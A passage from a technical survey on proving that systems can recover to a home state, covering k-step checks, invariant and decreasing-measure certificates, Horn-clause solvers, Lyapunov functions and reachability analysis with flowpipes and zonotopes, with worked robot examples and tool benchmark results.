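| The same, with sensor errors of up to 10% or 12.5% | 5 | yes | 637 s, 734 s |
| Following a car that brakes at up to 2 m/s² | 2 | yes | 43 s |
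| Following a car that brakes at up to 5 m/s² | 2 | no | 5 s |
| The same | 3 | no | 81 s |
| The same | 4 | no | 1,126 s |
| The same, with a safe controller that always brakes fully | 2 | yes | 38 s |

The first failure came from the definition of the levels. The counterexample was a car moving very slowly about half a metre from the crossing. Near zero speed, the thresholds for all four levels almost coincide, so a slow car can't reliably improve its level. Once Nigam and Talcott counted very slow cars as "safer", the proof succeeded for t = 5.

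In the car-following example, each extra tick multiplied the running time by about 14 to 16, so at that rate t = 5 would take more than four hours. All three answers were "no", and a longer period did not help. A more forceful controller got a "yes" with t = 2. But neither test of the sampling interval finished within the hour for this scenario, so the theorem doesn't extend that "yes" to a whole drive, and the car might still pass through a bad situation between samples. For the leader that brakes at up to 2 m/s², both tests succeeded, so the result holds for drives of any length.

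The longest period in these experiments, five ticks, is half a second of driving, which is enough to show that a controller corrects a small loss of distance. A plan to get a drone home over several minutes would need thousands of such steps, and the formula would be far too large for this method to solve unless each step covered much more time.

### Computing the smallest sufficient k

For some infinite models, an algorithm can find the smallest sufficient k or prove that none exists. In *Resilience of Well-structured Graph Transformation Systems*, Özkan and Würdemann (2021) define two properties. A system has *explicit resilience* if, whenever it enters a state in a set BAD, it can reach a state in a set SAFE within a given number k of steps. It has *bounded resilience* if some such k exists. If SAFE is the home set and BAD contains all other states, explicit resilience is k-step recoverability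 from the reachable states.

Both problems are undecidable in general. If SAFE is empty, a system is resilient exactly when it never enters BAD, so deciding resilience would decide reachability. Both become decidable for *strongly well-structured* systems, under one further assumption described below. The states of such a system are ordered so that every infinite sequence contains a state at least as large as an earlier one. If a smaller state can take a step, a larger one can take a single step to a state at least as large as the result. Petri nets qualify, since extra tokens never prevent a transition.

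The method requires that enlarging a SAFE state always gives another SAFE state, as with "at least one item in stock", and that shrinking a BAD state always gives another BAD state. A finite list of SAFE's smallest members then describes it completely. The algorithm works backwards, computing the states that can reach SAFE within one step, then two, and so on. Each of these sets also has a finite list of smallest members, and the order guarantees that the sets stop growing after finitely many rounds. So every reachable BAD state can recover only if a single k works for all of them. This result does not cover the counter that has to return to exactly 0, because 1 is larger than 0 but is not a home state.

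The algorithm also needs a list of the smallest reachable states as input. It has to test only those in BAD, because larger states can do whatever smaller ones can. This list can be computed for Petri nets. Without it, both problems are undecidable even for strongly well-structured systems.

A forward search can't produce the list by itself because a round without progress doesn't show that the search has finished, as it does in the backward search. Suppose a shop starts with one item, receives deliveries of one item, and sells only in pairs. After one move it has two items, which adds no smaller state to the list. After the next move it may have none, which is a smaller state.

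If the list is missing, Özkan and Würdemann bound k from both sides. The states found within some number of moves give a lower bound on the k needed. If any of them is a BAD state that can't recover, the system is not resilient. Starting the search from all states at least as large as the initial one gives an upper bound. They can compute the upper bound when the system's rules can be run in reverse. If it is finite, the system is resilient.

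The algorithm was tested on a supply chain with a production site, a warehouse and two stores. Customers buy items and accidents destroy stock, and the system has recovered when the warehouse and both stores each have at least one item. A simple argument shows that 17 steps are enough, and the algorithm found that the minimum is 6. The stopping test has to check the whole backward set, because the list of smallest BAD states that could recover was the same for k = 3, 4 and 5, and then grew at k = 6. A program that checked only the BAD states would have stopped too early and answered "no".

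As with AG EF H, "can reach" in these definitions may depend on helpful moves by the environment. In another of their examples, a system and its environment take turns, with the system building connections between two places and the environment deleting them. The computed k of 13 is enough for some sequence of deletions, but not for every one.

The choice of BAD also matters, because resilience matches recoverability only when BAD contains every state outside SAFE. Özkan and Würdemann mostly use the states that directly follow an interference by the environment. They construct a system that can always recover from those states within one step, but that can make a wrong move of its own into a state from which it cannot recover. That system is resilient to interference but not recoverable.

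*Resilience of Graph Transformation Systems* (Özkan, 2023) extends the decidability results to further classes of systems whose states are graphs and whose moves rewrite small parts of them. The results require a limit on the length of paths in the graphs and other conditions that vary by class. Some of these conditions concern only the individual rewrite rules, so a designer can check them before exploring any states.

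## Proving recovery with an invariant and a decreasing measure

A k-step formula contains one copy of the model for every move on the way home, so a long way home makes it too large to solve. A proof can avoid the copies by showing that, wherever the system is, some single move brings it closer to home. It needs a set J of states and a function V that gives each state in J a whole number, roughly a distance from home. Together they certify that the system is recoverable if they meet three conditions:

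1. Every initial state lies in J.
2. No permitted move leaves J.
3. V is never negative on J, and from every state of J outside H some permitted move lowers V.

Conditions 1 and 2 make J an invariant, so it contains every reachable state. From any reachable state s outside H, condition 3 gives a move to a state with a smaller V, and by condition 2 that state is also in J. If it is still outside H, the same argument applies to it. V falls by at least one each time and can't go below 0, so these moves reach H in at most V(s) steps.

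V(s) bounds the number of moves separately for each state s, so no single k has to work for all states. No k works for the counter that can rise without limit and falls by one per move, but V = n is a certificate for it, with J containing all states.

For the guarded corridor robot, let J be b ≥ x and V be x. Suppose the battery holds B units and the corridor has L cells beyond the charger.

- The robot starts at (0, B), where b ≥ x holds.
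- As before, the guard b ≥ x + 2 keeps b ≥ x true after an outward move, and no other move can break it.
- Away from the charger, x is at least 1, so b ≥ x leaves the robot the unit of charge it needs for an inward move, which lowers x by one.

The proof doesn't depend on the values of B and L. If both are a million, the model has about 10¹² states and the longest trip home takes 500,000 moves, but the proof is still the same three lines. For five independent robots, J requires b ≥ x for each robot and V is the sum of their distances, so the proof grows linearly with the number of robots, while the number of states grows exponentially.

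*Semiflows, Home Spaces, and Home States* (2025) describes an even simpler case. Designers usually guarantee that a Petri net can return to its initial state by adding a reset that works in every reachable state. V is then 0 in the initial state and 1 in every other state, and the only thing left to check is that the reset works in every state of J.

Sometimes no single certificate works for all sizes. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025), which constructs controllers from specifications with unspecified parameters, points out that each controller from the standard construction has a decreasing measure, but a correct family of controllers may have no single measure that covers every member.

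### Measures that are not single numbers

Every recoverable system has a certificate, because J can be the reachable set and V the length of the shortest path home. But a tool must also express J and V as formulas, and sometimes no formulas of the permitted kind exist.

Suppose the robot works in a tower and is home when it reaches the ground floor. Each floor is L cells long, and the stairs down are always at the far end. On floor f, with d cells left to the stairs, the robot needs d + 1 + (f − 1)(L + 1) moves. For a fixed L, this formula is linear in f and d. One proof that covers every L needs the product of f and L, which no linear formula can replace.

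The pair (f, d) works if we compare floors first and distances second. Walking lowers d on the same floor, and taking the stairs lowers f, after which d can take any value. The pair can't decrease forever. A relation is *well-founded* if it allows no infinite chain, and the proof above works with any well-founded relation in place of "V is smaller".

The proof is unsound without the measure. Kura and Unno (2026), in *Solving First-Order Fixed-Point Logics*, use a program that subtracts one from x until x is 0. If we only require that every state outside H has a move that stays in J, then J can be the set of all integers, even though the program counts down forever from −1. If each move must also follow a well-founded relation, J can't contain −1, because −1, −2, −3, … would be an infinite chain.

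### Letting a solver look for the certificate

The three conditions are implications in which J and the measure are unknown. Writing R(s, t) for "the move from s to t makes progress", we get

- I(s) ⇒ J(s)
- J(s) ∧ (s → t) ⇒ J(t)
- J(s) ∧ ¬H(s) ⇒ ∃t: (s → t) ∧ R(s, t)

together with the requirement that R is well-founded. Implications of this form with unknown predicates are called *Horn clauses*, and the ∃ in the third makes it an *existential Horn clause*. A solver tries to find formulas for J and R that make all of them true.

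Beyene and colleagues generate such clauses for any CTL formula, in time proportional to the formula's length. For AG EF H, their rules introduce a second invariant for the states on the way to H. This invariant can always be J itself, since no move leaves J. The clauses have a solution exactly when the program satisfies the formula, but no algorithm can find one in every case.

*CTL\* Verification and Synthesis using Existential Horn Clauses* (Carelli and Grumberg, 2024) extends the translation to CTL\*, a logic that contains both CTL and the linear-time logic of individual runs. The translation also handles *fairness conditions*, which exclude runs such as one where a waiting robot never gets to use a shared charger. The paper proves the translation sound and relatively complete. The completeness is only relative because a solution may exist as a set of states that no formula available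 to the solver can express.

Their method can also fill gaps in a program. An engineer could leave the guard on the robot's outward moves blank and ask for one that makes the robot recoverable. A guard that never allows outward moves would qualify, so the specification should also require that the robot can reach, say, cell 5.

Cook and Koskinen's *Reasoning about nondeterminism in programs* (2013) instead restricts the program's choices until a claim about some run becomes a claim about all remaining runs, which older tools can prove. When the robot is away from the charger, deleting every move except the inward one fixes the policy of driving straight home. The restriction must leave the system a way to continue. Otherwise, a tool could delete every move and then prove anything about the remaining runs, since there are none. According to *Reasoning About Non-Determinism in Programs*, an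 abstract of a talk on the same technique, this requires a *recurrence set*, roughly a set of states in which the system can always stay.

Beyene and colleagues argue that this search can fail because it can't undo a bad early restriction, whereas their solver can replace a bad choice. In their experiments, they built the templates for these choices from the program text, numbering the branches and making each free input a linear function of the program's variables.

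Fioravanti, Pettorossi and colleagues (2011), in *Generalization Strategies for the Verification of Infinite State Systems*, avoid templates. They write the model and the CTL formula as a logic program, specialise it to the initial states and the formula, and then evaluate it from the bottom up. Specialising first keeps the evaluation from generating infinitely many irrelevant states. They have to merge similar cases to make the specialisation terminate. Merging too much can keep the evaluation from terminating, and merging too little can make the whole check very slow.

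### Finding a certificate costs more than checking one

For linear models, the usual method is to choose a *template*, a formula with unknown coefficients, and solve for the coefficients. Suppose a tool looks for an invariant b ≥ px + q for the robot. An outward move has to stay in J, so b − 1 ≥ p(x + 1) + q must follow from b ≥ px + q and b ≥ x + 2. By Farkas' lemma, a linear inequality follows from others when we can multiply them by non-negative weights and add the results to get that inequality or a stronger one. With weights λ and μ, the terms in b require λ + μ = 1 and the terms in x require λp + μ = p.

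One solution is p = 1, q = 0, λ = 0 and μ = 1, which gives the invariant b ≥ x. The outward move would also pass with q = −1, but J would then contain (1, 0), where the robot is stuck, which violates condition 3.

The term λp makes the constraints nonlinear because it is a product of two unknowns. When J is known, p is a number and the constraints are linear. Ben-Amram, Genaim and Ouaknine (2025), in *Termination Analysis of Linear-Constraint Programs*, explain that searching for the invariant and the measure together always produces such products. The problem is decidable over the real numbers, but deciding it may take exponential time.

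Searching for J and the measure together also helps, because the conditions the measure must meet guide the search for J. In one of their examples, a loop runs while x is not negative. The variable y starts at 1, and each pass lowers x by at least y and raises y by at least 1. The measure x works only if we know that y stays at 1 or more, and the joint search finds both the measure and this invariant.

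The survey concerns loops in which every run must end, and its results also apply to recovery once the system follows a fixed recovery policy. The table shows how much computation is needed for a single loop described by linear inequalities.

| Task | Fractions allowed | Whole numbers only |
|---|---|---|
| Check a given linear J and V | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decide whether a linear V exists, for all starting states | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
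| Decide whether a linear V exists, for a given set of starting states | PSPACE-hard, perhaps undecidable | Ackermann-hard |

For the coNP-complete problems, a short counterexample can prove that the answer is no, and solvers often handle these problems well. The problem in the last row is much harder, and it is the one that matters for recoverability, because whether a system is recoverable depends on what it can reach from its initial states. Over the rational numbers, this problem is PSPACE-hard even for loops that we already know terminate.

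Searching for a decreasing measure takes less computation if whole-number variables are allowed to take fractional values, but the search can then miss a measure that works on whole numbers. Ben-Amram and colleagues give a loop that replaces x₂ by x₂ − 2x₁ + 1 as long as x₂ ≤ x₁ and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. On whole numbers, x₁ + x₂ falls at every step. If fractions are allowed, no decreasing measure exists, because the loop leaves (½, ½) unchanged and runs forever.

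A reviewer who receives J and V can check them without repeating the search, using three solver queries that each look for a violation of one condition. If the system has finitely many moves in each state, the third query looks for a state where none of them lowers V, which takes no quantifier alternation. If a move involves a real number, such as a steering angle, the certificate should also specify which value to choose.

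It also doesn't matter how the certificate was found. *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (2026) uses language models to propose measures for programs with a single loop. A wrong proposal wastes some time, but it can't produce a false "yes" if a solver checks it.

### What current tools solve

In *Computation Tree Logic Guided Program Repair*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) compared their tool CTLExpert with FuncTion, an earlier analyser, on 83 programs with CTL properties. The programs came from FuncTion's own evaluation and average about 26 lines.

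| Type of property | Programs | CTLExpert | FuncTion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every run ends | 15 | 10 | 6 |
| Some run reaches a state (EF) | 25 | 17 | 9 |
| Every request gets a response | 32 | 16 | 6 |
| Two conditions each recur for ever | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| One condition holds until another | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Condition after a fixed number of steps | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 83 | 47 (56.6%) | 23 (27.7%) |

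None of the categories is AG EF. AG EF requires the EF property to hold in every state the program can reach, so the 68% on EF is probably too high an estimate for it. Liu and colleagues report that both tools have difficulty finding useful invariants for infinite loops, and a system that has to stay recoverable usually runs in such a loop. CTLExpert also fails when a loop has no explicit exit condition or when no linear measure proves that the loop ends.

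They also report 88.5% on code from real projects such as OpenSSL and FFmpeg, against 76.9% for the tool Ultimate. That test has little bearing on recoverability, because every property it checked was a claim about all runs. They had also shortened the code for each bug to fewer than 100 lines.

The most direct evidence on AG EF is older and limited to a few small programs. Beyene and colleagues proved AG EF p for a 43-line fragment of Windows and a 70-line part of PostgreSQL in 0.3 seconds each, compared with 1 and 2 seconds for an earlier tool by Cook and others. They also proved a conditional version, "whenever p holds, some run leads to q", for three Windows fragments of up to 370 lines, in under a second each. These results show that the method works on real control code when linear formulas are enough, but five programs are too few to estimate a success rate.

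More recent solvers work on *fixed-point logic*, which can express recoverability with two equations. The first defines the set of recoverable states as its smallest solution, as in the backward search on a finite model. The second defines the largest set of recoverable states that no move leaves, and the system is recoverable if this set contains every initial state. MuVal, a solver for this logic, settled 148 of 159 problems in *Program Verification via Predicate Constraint Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (2020). Another tool, Mu2CHC, also settled 148, but not the same ones. It failed on five termination problems that needed pairs of measures or measures defined case by case, and MuVal failed on five temporal problems that Mu2CHC solved.

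*A Primal-Dual Perspective on Program Verification Algorithms* (2025) found a similar pattern on larger collections of 335 termination problems and 202 problems in fixed-point logic. Its prototype, MuStrat, solved slightly fewer problems than MuVal in total, but it solved 6 termination problems and 7 fixed-point problems on which MuVal ran out of time. Kura and Unno have since built a new method on top of MuVal that replaces the smallest-solution equations with largest-solution ones guarded by a generalised well-founded relation. Running several of these solvers in parallel takes little effort compared with writing a certificate by hand. Their scores can't be compared with CTLExpert's because the problems are different.

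### Lyapunov functions and neural certificates

When a state changes continuously, V can be a real number, and condition 3 becomes a requirement on how fast V changes. If the state x follows dx/dt = f(x, u), where u is a control input such as motor power, then V changes at the rate ∇V · f(x, u). In every state of J outside H, some u must make this rate at most −ε, for one fixed ε > 0. Since V is never negative, a system that starts at x reaches H within V(x)/ε units of time.

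Control engineers have long used a weaker version, the *control Lyapunov function*, which must decrease everywhere except at a target point but may do so ever more slowly. Suppose the robot brakes as it nears the charger, so that its distance x follows dx/dt = −x. V = x always falls, but x halves every 0.7 seconds and never reaches 0. If H is instead a docking zone x ≤ 0.1, then V falls at a rate of at least 0.1 per second outside it, and a robot at x = 10 docks after 4.6 seconds. A measure that must drop by a whole unit at each step can't keep falling forever without reaching H. If the measure is real-valued, a reviewer should check that the proof gives a fixed minimum decrease, ε > 0.

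A *reach-avoid function* W also proves that the system avoids bad states on the way. It starts at 0 or below, is positive in every bad state, and falls at rate ε or faster until the system gets home. For the homeward robot, whose x and b both fall at rate 1, W = 1.1x − b works. It falls at rate 0.1 and is positive wherever the battery is empty away from the charger. W can't go below −10, so it can't keep falling forever, and every inbound robot with b ≥ 1.1x gets home. The states between b = x and b = 1.1x can also get home, but this W doesn't prove it. A factor of 1.01 would leave out fewer states, but x − b can't prove recovery because it stays constant on the way home.

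Both kinds of function identify states from which the system can recover, so they give an inner bound on the recoverable set. Condition 2, that normal operation stays inside that region, needs its own proof. A paper that reports only a large "region of attraction" for a backup controller has therefore done half of a recoverability check.

If the dynamics and V are polynomials, each condition says that some polynomial is never negative on a region. Exact methods can check this over the real numbers, but their running time grows so fast with the number of variables that a solver may not finish. A faster test looks for a way to write the polynomial as a sum of squares, as in x² − 2xy + 2y² = (x − y)² + y². This is a convex optimisation problem, which computers solve reliably at moderate size. Its matrix has 66 rows for a polynomial of degree 4 in 10 variables and 1,771 rows for degree 6 in 20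 variables.

Some polynomials that are never negative aren't sums of squares, so a failed search leaves the answer unknown. The optimiser also rounds its numbers, so its result needs an exact check. If the tool searches for V and the control law at the same time, unknowns multiply each other again and the problem is no longer convex. Tools then usually alternate, fixing one while improving the other.

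*Automated Approach for Solving Infinite-state Polynomial Reachability Games* (2026) combines the invariant and the measure into one function f, for models with polynomial dynamics and an opponent. The only state where f has to be non-negative is the initial one, and the player can force a visit to the target from any state s where f(s) ≥ 0.

A neural network can also represent V, so there is no need to guess a template. Training adjusts the network until the conditions hold at many sampled states. Because they may still fail between the samples, a verifier then searches the whole region for violations, and any it finds are added to the training data. This makes a certificate easier to find but harder to check. Even for the simplest networks, built from linear pieces, finding a violation is NP-complete, and the time tends to grow quickly with the network's size. Close to a resting point,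 V and its rate of change both shrink towards zero, so small errors in the network can break the condition. Verifiers usually leave out a small neighbourhood of that point, so H has to contain that neighbourhood.

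## Continuous and hybrid dynamics: bounding reachable sets from outside and from inside

A certificate proves recovery without computing the system's trajectories back to recovery. If nobody can find a certificate, a tool can instead compute where the system goes. For continuous dynamics, it encloses all possible trajectories over some period in a chain of simple sets called a *flowpipe*.

Suppose the corridor robot drives home at speed 1, and the battery loses between 1 and 1.2 units per unit of distance, depending on the floor. Consider first two single states, which the robot may or may not be able to reach. From x = 5 with b = 5.5, the journey uses between 5 and 6 units, so the computed charge on arrival lies between −0.5 and 0.5, where a negative value means that the battery runs out on the way. As an outer bound, this interval doesn't prove whether the robot gets home. From x = 5 with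 b = 6.1, the charge on arrival lies between 0.1 and 1.1, so the robot gets home whatever the floor is like.

Because the robot follows a fixed policy here, an outer bound is enough for a "yes". To learn whether the robot in the first case can really end up stranded, we need an inner bound.

### Building the flowpipe

A tool advances in time steps of length δ. For a linear system, dx/dt = Ax plus an uncertain input, each step goes as follows:

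1. Multiply the current set by the matrix e^(Aδ), which gives the set at the end of the step.
2. Enclose the sets at the start and the end in one convex set, to cover the moments between them.
3. Enlarge the result by an error term, because trajectories curve between the two moments.
4. Enlarge it again by everything the uncertain input can do during the step.

For the robot at (5, 6.1) with one-second steps, x lies between 4 and 5 and b between 4.9 and 6.1 in the first piece of the flowpipe. In the fifth, x lies between 0 and 1 and b between 0.1 and 2.1. The charge is positive in all five pieces, so the battery never runs out on the way. The robot moves in a straight line, so step 3 adds nothing.

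It does add something if the robot brakes near the charger, so that dx/dt = −x. A trajectory then curves below the straight line between its endpoints, by at most δ²/8 times the largest acceleration. For x up to 1, this bound is 0.031 with half-second steps and 0.008 with quarter-second steps.

Nonlinear systems have no such matrix. A common approach replaces the dynamics with a linear approximation around the middle of the current set, then bounds the neglected terms over the whole set. If the dynamics contain x², and the set extends a distance r either side of its middle, the neglected term can be as large as r². Doubling the set's width therefore quadruples the error bound, which widens the next set further. This feedback is usually why nonlinear flowpipes blow up, and why their success depends so much on the size of the initial set.

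Linear systems have their own source of growth in the computed set, the *wrapping effect*. Suppose the state circles the origin, as the position and velocity of a small pendulum do in suitable units, and the tool stores each set as a box with horizontal and vertical sides. If a step turns a square by 45°, the smallest such box around the result is √2 times as wide. After eight steps the true set is the original square again, but the box is 16 times as wide. With steps of 1°, the box grows about 480-fold per turn, so shortening the step reduces the curvature error but can increase the wrapping error.

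### Shapes that lose less

A *zonotope* reduces wrapping because it can turn with the dynamics. It consists of a centre and a list of vectors called generators, and its points are the centre plus each generator multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1. A linear map sends a zonotope to another zonotope, which the tool computes exactly by transforming the centre and the generators. Uncertain inputs add new generators at every step, so the tool occasionally has to replace some of them with a coarser set, which brings back a little wrapping.

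In *Hybrid Polynomial Zonotopes* (2025), Xie, Zhang and Alanwar compare several extensions of this idea and add their own, which is in the second-to-last row of the table.

| Set | Description | What it cannot represent exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Box | a range for each variable | any relation between variables |
| Zonotope | centre plus generators | asymmetric shapes, such as a triangle |
| Constrained zonotope | a zonotope whose factors must satisfy linear equations | curved or separate pieces |
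| Constrained polynomial zonotope | also allows products and powers of factors | separate pieces |
| Hybrid zonotope | a constrained zonotope with extra factors that can only be −1 or 1 | curved pieces |
| Hybrid polynomial zonotope | combines the previous two | few shapes that arise in practice, but it is costly to query |
| Taylor model | a polynomial in time and the initial state, plus an error interval | separate pieces |

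For the braking robot, a Taylor model of the position is x₀(1 − t + t²/2) plus an error between −0.021 and 0, valid for half a second and starting positions x₀ up to 1. The formula keeps the dependence on x₀, so the tool can identify which starting positions cause problems. A box would give only a single range of positions for all starting positions.

A more precise shape takes more computation, and the requirement determines how much precision is necessary. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) describes the linear part of a yearly competition between verification tools. One task is to bound the distances in a platoon of three vehicles whose radio link can fail at any moment. The tool CORA proved a bound of 50 metres in 7.8 seconds. Proving a tighter bound of 42 metres took 25 seconds, with steps less than half as long and up to twice as many generators.

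### Jumps

On a whole trip, the robot leaves the charger with 10 units of charge and must turn back by the time its charge has fallen to the guard, the line b = 1.2x + 0.1. It reaches this line at (4.125, 5.05) on a floor that uses 1.2 units per unit of distance, and at (4.5, 5.5) on a floor that uses 1 unit. All the latest turning points lie on the straight segment between these two. If the robot turns earlier, it has more charge to spare.

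A tool has to intersect the outbound flowpipe with the guard and then start the inbound flowpipe from the intersection. If it encloses the segment in one box, the box contains the corner (4.5, 5.05). A robot there could be 0.35 units short, so the answer is "unknown", although no run leads to that corner. Splitting the segment into five boxes, each 0.075 wide, proves that the robot always gets home, because it has 0.01 units left even from the worst corner. A single zonotope with centre (4.3125, 5.275) and one generator (0.1875, 0.225) also works, because it coincides with the segment, and every robot on the segment gets home with at least 0.1 units left.

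CORA looks for this kind of alignment automatically. Althoff and colleagues describe how, for several hybrid benchmarks, it projects the last set before the guard onto the guard and uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which the projection extends most. It then encloses the intersection along those directions.

Splitting keeps the sets tight but increases their number. Each of the robot's modes has only one successor, so the robot can visit them in only one order. If any of three modes could follow at each switch, 20 switches would allow 3²⁰ sequences, about 3.5 × 10⁹. Merging all the sets that arrive in the same mode keeps their number small, but the merged set includes states that no sequence produces, and the computation carries those states into the next switch.

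Hybrid zonotopes avoid listing the sequences. A hybrid zonotope with n two-valued factors can describe up to 2ⁿ pieces, so 32 factors are enough to label all 3.5 × 10⁹ sequences. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis for Piecewise Affine Systems* (Xie, Betz and colleagues, 2025) uses them for systems whose state space is divided into regions with different linear dynamics. At each time step, the algorithm cuts the current set along the borders between regions, moves each piece by its region's dynamics, and takes the union. The description stays compact, but to check whether any piece contains a state with an empty battery, a solver has to search over the values of the two-valued factors, which can take exponential time.

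For the platoon, CORA and its competitor JuliaReach instead used *continuization*, which replaces the switching system with a single continuous one whose parameters can vary over a range that covers both modes. This covers every possible switching sequence, but it also includes behaviour that belongs to neither mode.

The number of jumps is by itself a poor predictor of difficulty. One competition model, an electromechanical car brake, makes 1,001 jumps within a tenth of a second, and JuliaReach checked it in 0.1 seconds. The brake has one mode, and a clock determines when it jumps, so the analysis does not have to branch. A model of a spacecraft that can abort its approach at any moment within four hours took CORA 239 seconds, and JuliaReach has no result for it. In this model, the jump can occur from states spread over the entire approach.

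### Who chooses which variable

The interval from −0.5 to 0.5 for the robot at (5, 5.5) doesn't show who picks the value. If the question is whether some floor lets the robot get home, the answer is yes. If the question is whether every floor does, the answer is no. A recovery check has to state this for each variable:

for all starting states x₀ in S, there is a control u such that for all disturbances w there is a time s ≤ T at which the system is in H.

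As in the k-step formula, "there exists" applies only to what the system chooses. That includes the arrival time s, because it doesn't matter exactly when the robot gets home. The method of Goubault and colleagues accepts any number of alternations between "for all" and "there exists".

The order of the quantifiers specifies what the system knows when it chooses. Suppose wind changes the robot's speed to anything between 0.9 and 1.1. From x = 5, a robot that can see the charger drives until it arrives, which takes between 4.5 and 5.6 seconds. If the driving time comes before the wind in the formula, the robot must fix that time in advance. After five seconds, it can be up to half a unit short of the charger or half a unit beyond it, so this version of the formula is false unless the docking zone is wide enough.

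In the vehicle model of Goubault and colleagues, both control and disturbance stay constant over the control period, and their method does not quantify over functions of time. This restriction doesn't matter for the battery, because a constant drain of 1.2 is the worst case. In a system that oscillates, a disturbance that changes in rhythm with the motion can do much more harm than any constant one. Chaining many short periods, with a new control and a new disturbance in each, covers such cases, but every period adds quantifier alternations. The problem then becomes a game, which the next section discusses.

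### Why inner bounds are harder

An outer bound can cover any error by growing, but an inner bound has to shrink by the amount of the error. If the errors add up to more than the width of the set, the inner bound becomes empty, which is still sound but useless.

The method that Goubault and Putot developed in earlier work uses a generalised mean-value theorem. Let f be the outcome, such as the final position, and m its value when all variables are at their midpoints. Suppose the system chooses u, which can vary by r either side of its midpoint, and does not choose w, which can vary by q. Bounds on the derivatives say that f changes by at least a and at most A per unit of u, and by at least c and at most C per unit of w. Then, if m is known exactly, the outcomes that the system can achieve for every w

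- include everything within a·r − C·q of m, provided that this number is not negative;
- lie within A·r − c·q of m.

The inner bound uses the smallest effect that the derivative bounds allow for the system's choice and the largest they allow for the disturbance. The outer bound does the reverse. The two coincide when f is linear and move apart as f becomes more nonlinear. Splitting the variables' ranges into smaller pieces tightens the derivative bounds, which brings the inner and outer bounds closer together.

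For example, the car from the section on k-step recovery starts between 0.05 and 0.1 and has to reach 0.49 within half a second. It can travel at least 0.495 in that time even against the drift, and the method allows another 0.005 for drift. So the car can get to every position from 0.105 to 0.05 + 0.495 − 0.005 = 0.54, whatever its starting position and the drift. This range includes 0.49, so the recovery is proved. The true upper limit is 0.545, and the method gives a lower one because it counts the drift twice, but the proof still holds here.

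Goubault and colleagues also state that the car cannot reach the target from any position between −0.1 and 0. This is wrong for positions close to 0. A car that starts at 0 and drives straight ahead is inside the target after half a second, at 0.495 or beyond, even against the worst drift. Their sample calculation adds the target interval where the definition subtracts it, and treats the driving time as if the car did not choose it. Under the paper's own rules, the test leaves these positions undecided. Calculating one run by hand was enough to find the error, and a reviewer can use the same method to test any claim that recovery is impossible.

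Inner bounds also get looser with several variables, because the same choice must work for all of them. If the robot must be at the dock and have charge left at the same moment, it cannot pick one driving time for its position and another for its charge. In its simplest form, the method treats each choice as "there exists" for one component of the outcome and as "for all" in the others. Goubault and colleagues therefore also prove indirectly that every state in a box can recover. They negate the recovery condition, which swaps all the quantifiers, and compute an outer bound for the negation. If that outer bound excludes failure, the whole box belongs to the inner bound on the recoverable set.

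They report both bounds for a vehicle with a position (x, y) and a heading. For x, the inner bound runs from −0.96 to 2.96 and the outer from −1.01 to 3.01, so the two nearly match. For y, the inner bound runs from −0.99 to 0.99 and the outer from −1.94 to 1.94. The tool cannot determine whether the vehicle can reach the y values between these bounds, which make up almost half of the outer range. Both calculations took milliseconds.

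A tool can also start from H and run the dynamics backwards. At the charger, the robot needs a charge of at least 0. One unit of distance away, it needs at least 1 unit of charge on the floor that drains the battery least and 1.2 on the floor that drains it most. The states from which the robot succeeds on every floor are the intersection of the sets for the individual floors, so at distance x the condition is b ≥ 1.2x. The states from which it succeeds on some floor are the union, b ≥ x. In the first example, (5, 5.5) is in the union but not the intersection, so success depends on the floor, while (5, 6.1) is in both. For linear systems, Goubault and colleagues point to more scalable methods that do this backward computation with constrained zonotopes.

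H should be a docking zone rather than a point, as in the robust proofs described earlier. If H requires x to be exactly 0 at a prescribed time, the solution set can have zero volume. Goubault and colleagues note that guaranteed numerical methods generally find no inner bound in that case.

Boundary methods use the fact that trajectories of an ordinary differential equation with unique solutions do not cross, so states that start inside a set stay inside its moving boundary. A tool can enclose this boundary in a thin outer flowpipe. At each moment, the region that the flowpipe surrounds is an inner bound on the reachable set, once one simulated run from inside the initial set confirms that the region contains reachable states. The method needs fixed inputs, because uncertain inputs let trajectories from the same state separate.

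Following boundaries also reduces the computation needed for outer bounds. In *Approximate Computation of Reach Sets in Hybrid Systems*, Ravi and Shyamasundar compute the reachable set by following only part of the initial set's boundary. For example, an inbound robot can leave a box of states only through the sides where x or b is smallest, because both decrease. Every state reached outside the box therefore lies on a trajectory through one of those two sides.

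### What the tools manage

The 2026 competition on linear dynamics had two entrants, CORA and JuliaReach, and eight benchmarks. The table gives some of the running times, all measured on the same machine. All the tasks required outer bounds, because the tools had to show that a system stays within limits.

| Model | Continuous variables | CORA | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat spreading through a block | 125,000 | 1,193 s | 3,180 s, sampled moments only |
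| The same, finer mesh | 1,000,000 | no result | no result |
| Randomly generated system | 5,000 | 27 s | no result |
| Vibrating beam, constant load | 2,000 | 37 s | 3.7 s |
| Vibrating beam, load varies over time | 2,000 | 68 s | 869 s |
| Powertrain with three modes | 51 | 227 s | 0.009 s |
| Spacecraft, abort at minute 120 | 4 | 11 s | 1.2 s |
| Spacecraft, abort at any time up to minute 240 | 4 | 239 s | no result |
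| Platoon, unlimited time | three vehicles | 162 s | no result |

Methods for purely continuous linear systems handle far more continuous variables than any other method in this report. But the heat model has no inputs, and the tools only had to bound the temperature at one point. The random systems are also easier than their size suggests, because their parameters ensure that deviations, and therefore errors, die out quickly. They are useful as a test because the developers had not seen them in advance and could not tune their tools by hand. JuliaReach has no result beyond 100 variables. The results list a time of 779 seconds for its 100-variable run, although the accompanying note says that it crashed.

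The powertrain row shows that a single running time is weak evidence about a tool. JuliaReach used time steps 20 to 300 times as long as CORA's, which explains only part of the difference in running time. Althoff and colleagues decline to rank the tools because the problems are so diverse. Holzinger and Ladner (2026), in *ARCH-COMP'26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*, re-ran both tools and judged them repeatable. They had no tool to re-run in the category for piecewise constant dynamics, which is the corridor robot's class.

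Hybrid models are much smaller, and uncertain timing matters more than size. The competition's spacecraft task comes closest to a recovery check. No matter when it aborts, the spacecraft must avoid the target until minute 300, so the check covers every possible start time of the fallback manoeuvre. An initial analysis at sampled times suggested that aborting is safe until about minute 250, and the organisers added "presumably unsafe" variants with a possible abort at minute 260. An outer flowpipe that touches the target does not prove a collision. The task also tests only avoidance, while recovery would require the spacecraft to reach a safe state.

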